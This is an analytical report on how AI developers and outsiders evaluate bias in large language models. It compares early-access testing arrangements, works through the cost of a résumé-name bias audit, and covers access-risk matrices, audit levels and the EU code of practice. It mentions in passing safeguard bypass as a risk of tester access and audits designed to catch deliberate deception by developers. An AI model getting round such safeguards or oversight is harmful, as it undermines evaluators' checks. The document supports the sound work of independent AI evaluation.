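They looked for seven subjects. One was bias, stereotypes and representational harms (demeaning portrayals of a group). Another was disparate performance, where a model works less well for some groups than for others. The other five were sensitive content, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A study of hiring scores for different ethnic groups could fall under either of the first two.

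Each report got a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report with no evaluation scored 0, and a vague remark such as "we check for bias" scored 1. A concrete result with little explanation of the method scored 2, and a result with enough detail to understand it properly scored 3. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them. The scores therefore seem reliable, but they measure how fully a report describes a test, so a badly designed test could score 3 if it was well documented.

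Across all seven subjects, developers' reports scored an average of 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. On bias, 125 of the 186 release reports, about two-thirds, contained no evaluation. Outsiders produced 465 of the 684 entries on bias, and developers produced the other 219, which include the 125 reports scored zero because they had no evaluation. The table shows five developers' scores on bias.

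| Developer | Release reports | Developer's average score | Outside evaluations | Outsiders' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 2.0 | 27 | 2.8 |
| Cohere | 6 | 1.8 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.2 | 29 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 1.0 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Alibaba | 10 | 0.0 | 15 | 2.8 |

OpenAI averaged 1.5 over 17 release reports, and Meta averaged the same over eight. Elon Musk's xAI scored zero on bias and every other subject in all three of its reports.

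Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression that accounted for differences between developers, countries and years. It estimated that the odds of a developer's own report on bias reaching any given level of detail were about one thirty-eighth of the odds for an outside evaluation (a log-odds coefficient of −3.64).

That figure exaggerates the difference in quality because the team collected the two samples differently. It scored every release report on bias and gave a zero to those that never mentioned it. Outside papers usually entered the sample because a search for a subject such as bias had found them, so papers on other subjects added no zeros to the average. A fairer comparison would leave out the developers' zeros. The study's quarterly figures imply that the 61 release reports with any bias evaluation averaged about 2.1, much closer to the outsiders' scores. Most developers publish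 nothing on bias when they release a model, but those that do often publish concrete results.

Reuel and colleagues concluded that reporting on bias had declined. Their quarterly figures give the following yearly averages.

| Year | Release reports | Average score on bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 |

New developers who never reported on bias may account for part of the fall, but the team also found declines between successive releases from the same company. Meta reported on bias in some detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest, and the trends at Google and Anthropic were similar. The quarterly averages vary a good deal, and the average rose from 0.32 for the 22 reports of the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 for the 11 reports of the third. It is too early to tell whether that was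 a recovery or only reflected which companies released models that summer.

The team interviewed ten people at model developers in September 2025 to find out why reporting was thin. One, from a for-profit company, said that bias was "not a priority right now" and, given the political climate, "something we downplay." The same person said companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another interviewee thought companies paid more attention to toxic content than to bias because it was a greater threat to their reputation. This person also said that bias depends heavily on context and lacks good tests.

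Politics cannot explain the whole decline, because the lowest quarterly average since early 2022 was 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, before Trump won the election. The interviewees' other reasons, such as weak commercial incentives and the difficulty of measuring bias, applied throughout. Ten anonymous interviews are also a small sample, though people at AI companies have little reason to invent the admission about downplaying bias.

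The study looked for evaluations of social impacts. It also reviewed joint reports by developers and the best-known early testers, such as the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research, but left these reports out of its data because they dealt with other subjects, like biosecurity.

### Bias tests on public models

All the outside evaluations that Reuel and colleagues collected appeared after the models' release. They include 29 evaluations of bias in models from Anthropic, which had not published the weights of any model in the study. Outsiders can evidently study bias in a closed model in detail with the access any customer has. The regression also showed no clear connection between whether a model's weights were published and how detailed the evaluations of its bias were.

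Anthropic tested six models for political bias, including its own Claude and competitors such as GPT-5, Gemini, Grok and Llama, the technology site eWeek reported in *Anthropic*. The company used pairs of prompts and released its data so that others could check the results. Anthropic had an interest in the results because Claude was one of the models compared. But it was an outsider to the competing models and could test them without special access.

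In August 2026 The Washington Post tested leading models on contentious political questions and found that they consistently favored left-leaning arguments, according to *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026), a summary by the radio station WOAI. The summary doesn't give the test's design or the size of the effect, so it is weak evidence about the models, but it shows that a newspaper could run such a test on its own initiative.

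The same month, Danaé Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argued for continuous monitoring of how AI systems affect politics, so that policymakers and the public can understand and have a say in these effects. A single test before launch could not do this, because developers change their products afterward and new political questions come up. This monitoring needs steady funding and months or years of dependable access to the public product, which a week with an early checkpoint would not provide.

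### Refused, not invited, or able to do without

Bias researchers could be missing from early testing for three different reasons, and each would call for a different remedy.

Developers may have turned down researchers who asked to test unreleased models for bias, but no such case seems to be on the public record. That is weak evidence that refusals are rare, because rejected applicants have little reason to publicize them. OpenAI could partly settle the question for its own program by publishing how many people answered its December 2024 call, what they wanted to study and whom it accepted.

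Researchers may also not have needed early access. The hundreds of outside evaluations of released models support this, but the published record would look the same if many researchers had wanted early checkpoints and never got any.

The evidence best supports the explanation that nobody invited outside bias testers, at least in recent years. OpenAI's list of key areas for independent evaluation leaves out bias, and neither government institute lists it as a priority. An industry interviewee admitted to playing the subject down. But OpenAI sought fairness experts for its red-teaming network in 2023, so developers can invite bias testers without a change in the law.

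## The arrangements compared through one bias audit

A bias test requires little more than the ability to send prompts, so one small audit is a fair way to compare the arrangements. Their main terms are listed below.

| Arrangement | Who is admitted | When | Depth of access | Publication | Money | Bias in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute's agreements | Institute staff, other US agencies | Before and after release | Often safeguards reduced or removed | Reports on American models apparently halted since June 2026 | Public budget; payments between the parties not public | Not a listed priority |
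| UK institute's access | Institute staff | Usually before release | Has included safeguards switched off | Publishes some findings; terms not public | Public budget; payments between the parties not public | No, since February 2025 |
| 2026 US review framework | US agencies, then approved "trusted partners" | Before general release | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public; the order names only cybersecurity |
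| Private evaluators (OpenAI's terms) | Organizations OpenAI invites | Before release | Varies; can include reduced-safeguard models | OpenAI must approve in writing | Payment or credits offered | Not a key area |
| OpenAI's Red Teaming Network | Individual experts; applications closed in 2023 | Before or after release | Prompts, sometimes API | Nondisclosure agreement | Paid | Yes |
| OpenAI's December 2024 call | Safety researchers; closed in January 2025 | Before release | API; one team could not switch off the filter | No approval needed under the program's terms | Not public | Not excluded, but not among the examples |
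| OpenAI's research credits | University and nonprofit researchers | After release | Public API | No approval needed | Up to $1,000 in credits | Yes |
| Anthropic's research credits | Safety and alignment researchers | After release | Public API | Not public | Usually $1,000 in credits | Only if Anthropic counts it as safety |
| Ordinary API account | Any customer | After release | Public API | No approval needed at OpenAI | Customer pays | Yes, within the usage policy |

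### The audit and its price

Suppose a nonprofit wants to know whether a model treats identical résumés differently depending on the applicant's name. It writes résumés for one kind of job, adds names common in four ethnic groups, and sends each résumé to the model separately, asking whether the applicant should get an interview. An employer might send ten résumés at once and ask for the best, but the ten decisions would then depend on one another, because choosing one applicant means rejecting the others. The order of the list might also affect the result.

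Suppose also that the model selects 12% of applicants with one group's names and 10% with another's. An employer screening 50,000 people from each group would interview 1,000 fewer from the second. To find a gap of this size, the nonprofit has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. By the usual convention, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of independent decisions it needs for each group is

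n = (z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two selection rates, and the z values are 1.96 for 5% significance and 0.842 for 80% power. With rates of 12% and 10%, n = 7.85 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,840 decisions per group, so four groups need about 15,360.

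A résumé with instructions might take 1,500 tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge, and a short answer might take 200. At an assumed $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, each decision costs 1.25 cents and the whole run costs about $190. These prices are only for illustration, and anyone planning an audit should substitute current ones:

cost = decisions × (1,500 × input price + 200 × output price) / 1,000,000

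Changes to the audit's design can affect its cost more than the listed prices do. Developers usually charge for a model's written reasoning as output, so if the model reasoned for 2,000 tokens before each answer, the run would cost about $960. Comparing every pair of the four groups takes six comparisons. A standard correction for the added chance of a false alarm raises the total to about 23,700 decisions, which would cost roughly $300 with short answers. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 11% against 10%, would take about 14,750 decisions per group and cost about $740 for four groups.

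Pairing can make the audit much cheaper. The nonprofit sends the same résumé once under each name and looks at how often the decision changes, so differences between résumés no longer obscure the effect of the name. If d is the share of résumés on which the decision differs between two names, the number of résumés needed is

n = (z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × [d − (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

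Suppose the model selects 3% of the résumés only under the first name, 1% only under the second, and 9% under both. The rates are still 12% and 10%, but the two names get different decisions on just 4% of the résumés (d = 4%), so the nonprofit needs only about 780 résumés. Sending each under four names takes about 3,100 decisions and costs $39. If the model's decisions are erratic, d is larger and pairing helps less. The nonprofit can't know d in advance, so it would make sense to start with a pilot of a few hundred résumés.

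The larger saving is in labor, because somebody has to write or collect the résumés and check that they are realistic. Running one résumé thousands of times would avoid that work, but it would measure how the model treats that résumé and would be weak evidence of how it treats others. The nonprofit also needs several names for each group, since a single name may suggest an age or a social class as well as an ethnicity. The results of even a well-designed audit apply only to the jobs, instructions and model version it covers.

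### What stops the audit

On release day, very little prevents the audit. The nonprofit can open an ordinary account, and if that account allows 60 requests a minute, the full unpaired run would take a little over four hours. The prompts are harmless, so they should cause little trouble under the usage policy.

A $1,000 grant from OpenAI would pay for the basic run five times, but few organizations would wait months for a quarterly review to save $190. Credits would be more useful to a researcher who wanted to repeat the audit for many jobs, languages and models.

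Before release, the obstacles are different and have little to do with money. The nonprofit can't apply for access through either government institute, because the institutes' own staff and their government partners do the testing. It could suggest the audit to the institutes, but neither lists bias as a priority, and the US institute would probably not publish a result on an American model. Under the 2026 framework, the nonprofit would have to become a trusted partner, but there is no published way to apply.

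A contract with OpenAI would give the nonprofit early access but could restrict what it publishes. If OpenAI invited the nonprofit to test an unreleased model, even a week would be long enough, provided the résumés were ready. But OpenAI could then refuse to approve the findings for publication. If the contract included the exception for results from public models, the nonprofit could spend another $190 to repeat the audit after the launch and publish the second result. Without the exception, it might be less free to publish than a customer with no contract.

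OpenAI's Red Teaming Network covers the right subject, but OpenAI has not announced a way for new testers to join. The December 2024 call came closest to what the nonprofit needs. In nine days, the Spanish team that tested o3-mini sent about two-thirds as many requests as this audit requires. But the call closed after one round, and OpenAI might not have counted hiring bias as safety research.

### The case for keeping early access narrow

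Every additional tester adds another way for a model to leak. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert examine this risk in most detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense research organization. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts from developers, evaluators, government and civil society. Google supported the project, and as a developer it has an interest in how much access outsiders get. The paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's.

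Hurel and colleagues set out a matrix that rates kinds of access against kinds of risk. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps an attacker but is not the main means, and "low" that it contributes little. The table below shows three of the eight kinds of access.

| Risk | Sending prompts and reading answers | Reading the model's internals | Changing the model's internals |
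|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Reconstruction of how it was made | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Tampering with the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use in real attacks | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen logins | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after the test | Medium | Not applicable | High |

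The right to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, and sending prompts is among the least risky kinds of access. But sending prompts still gets one "high" rating, because attackers can use it to work out how to bypass safeguards. It can also help someone copy a model by collecting its answers in bulk. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this.

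In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon leaked onto BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. A tester who only sends prompts never holds the weights, so the résumé audit could not leak a model this way. It could still reveal that an unreleased model existed and roughly how good it was, which competitors and investors would like to know.

Providing access also takes time from the developer's staff, who are likely to be busiest just before a launch. For each category of risk, Hurel and colleagues recommend technical protections, such as limiting what each login can do, protecting it with hardware keys and making it expire automatically. They make the developer responsible for all of these. The developer and the tester share most of the other work, such as vetting people, training them in security and closing their accounts afterward. Much of this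 work is the same whether the tester is a small nonprofit or a large evaluator.

A developer that can support only a few outside groups in the weeks before a launch has good reason to favor those testing for catastrophic harm. A biased hiring tool also does real harm, since a rejected applicant rarely gets a second chance. But that harm builds up over many decisions, and an outsider can look for it on launch day for $190. The audit's low price is a reason not to give bias testers priority for early access.

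The matrix is limited evidence. Its ratings, which the paper calls indicative, are based on expert judgment, published research and reported incidents. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and several of the incidents the paper describes did not involve outside evaluators. The matrix also rates the risks of access but not the benefits. Google's funding is less worrying because the paper rejects a "blanket restriction" on testers' access and recommends protections matched to each test.

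### The case for admitting more testers

Bias testers can make a fairly good argument from the matrix, because most of the high ratings are for access that the résumé audit doesn't need. The nonprofit could use the version with its safeguards on, and it has no reason to see the model's internals or training data. The main remaining danger is that someone misuses the login. A developer could reduce that danger with an interface restricted to the agreed task, which the paper also recommends. An interface that accepted only résumés in a set format, and returned only a yes or a no, would be of little use to someone who stole the login.

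The developer could also run the nonprofit's prompts itself and send back the answers, without giving the nonprofit a login. The nonprofit would then have to trust that the answers were complete and came from the right model, and the developer would see the whole test in advance. That may be acceptable for a first look before launch, since the nonprofit can check the result on the public version.

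Bias in one developer's model can end up in dozens of hiring tools, and correcting the model once is easier than correcting every tool. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage, uses the same reasoning to recommend auditing developers, since improvements there benefit the products built on their models. It also argues that outsiders can counter groupthink and the commercial pressure to approve a launch, and neither problem is confined to weapons and hacking.

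The paper proposes that independent auditors get deep, secure access to confidential information and examine whole companies, including their models, decision-making and computing hardware. It describes four levels of audit.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through an API, and limited internal information | $300,000–$600,000 |
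| 2 | Months at least | Parts of the model's internals, internal records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models in full, and any company activity | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything, with checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the first level for all developers near the frontier and the second, soon, for the most advanced. It describes the third as very difficult at present and the fourth as infeasible. Its cost estimates are rough, but even the cheapest audit would cost over 1,500 times as much as the résumé run. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the $190 for that run covers only the model's answers, not the nonprofit's staff.

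Bias is a small part of the plan. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. The glossary lists "biased outputs" as an example of unintended behavior if they are serious enough to risk large-scale harm. A two-point gap in a widely used hiring model might qualify, but an auditor with limited time could easily decide it didn't.

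The nonprofit would most likely take part as a subcontractor. The paper proposes that specialist firms, universities and civil-society experts combine their skills under a lead auditor, who would take responsibility for the whole audit. The lead auditor would decide whether to include the résumé test. The company's board would receive the full report, but the public might see only a summary, which the company could write as long as the auditor attested that it was fair. The nonprofit could have better access than it has now but less control over how the public learned of its findings.

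Another of the paper's proposals, "safe harbors," would help researchers who work alone. Governments and developers would create rules that protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they disclose problems responsibly and don't misuse what they learn. A study of slurs needs this protection, though the résumé audit hardly does. Developers could promise it in their own terms without waiting for a law, but it would not give anyone early access.

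Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators that could gain business from it, including METR and Apollo Research, and Brundage's own institute promotes audits. But the paper also proposes that auditors disclose financial ties and avoid depending heavily on one client, and that an oversight body be able to withdraw their accreditation. It cites Enron as a warning, because the company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing.

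A public body that selected researchers, as Harrington and Vermeulen proposed in 2024, would suit the nonprofit better than a market for large audits. A developer could also start on its own by reserving a few places before each launch for outside tests that need only prompts. OpenAI already vets cybersecurity researchers who want models with fewer restrictions, but Hurel and colleagues point out that this program does not cover other kinds of testing.

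### What the EU code requires

European rules already go further than anything in the United States or Britain. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the binding AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about five to 15 companies. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant companies have signed, and the Commission's powers to enforce the underlying obligations took effect on August 2, 2026.

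Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for "systemic risk," broadly a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can do without outside evaluators only if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. Evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict security rules, and they should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. The full risk assessment must take place before the model goes on sale.

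The code also covers testing after release, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Unless the model counts as similarly safe, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish criteria for judging applications. They may not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, whereas OpenAI's published contract excerpts set no deadline.

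These terms would suit the nonprofit very well if bias counted as a systemic risk, but the code leaves that decision largely to the developer. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Non-discrimination is only one of the examples that companies must consider when they look for further risks, and "discriminatory bias" is listed as a possible source of risk. A further risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on the model. Bias in ranking résumés could meet the last two conditions but would probably fail the first, because much weaker models can rank résumés unfairly too.

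The AI Act treats hiring software separately, as a high-risk use of AI with its own requirements. These fall mainly on the companies that supply and use the hiring tool, and they don't give outside researchers early access to the underlying model. Their start has also been delayed to December 2, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.
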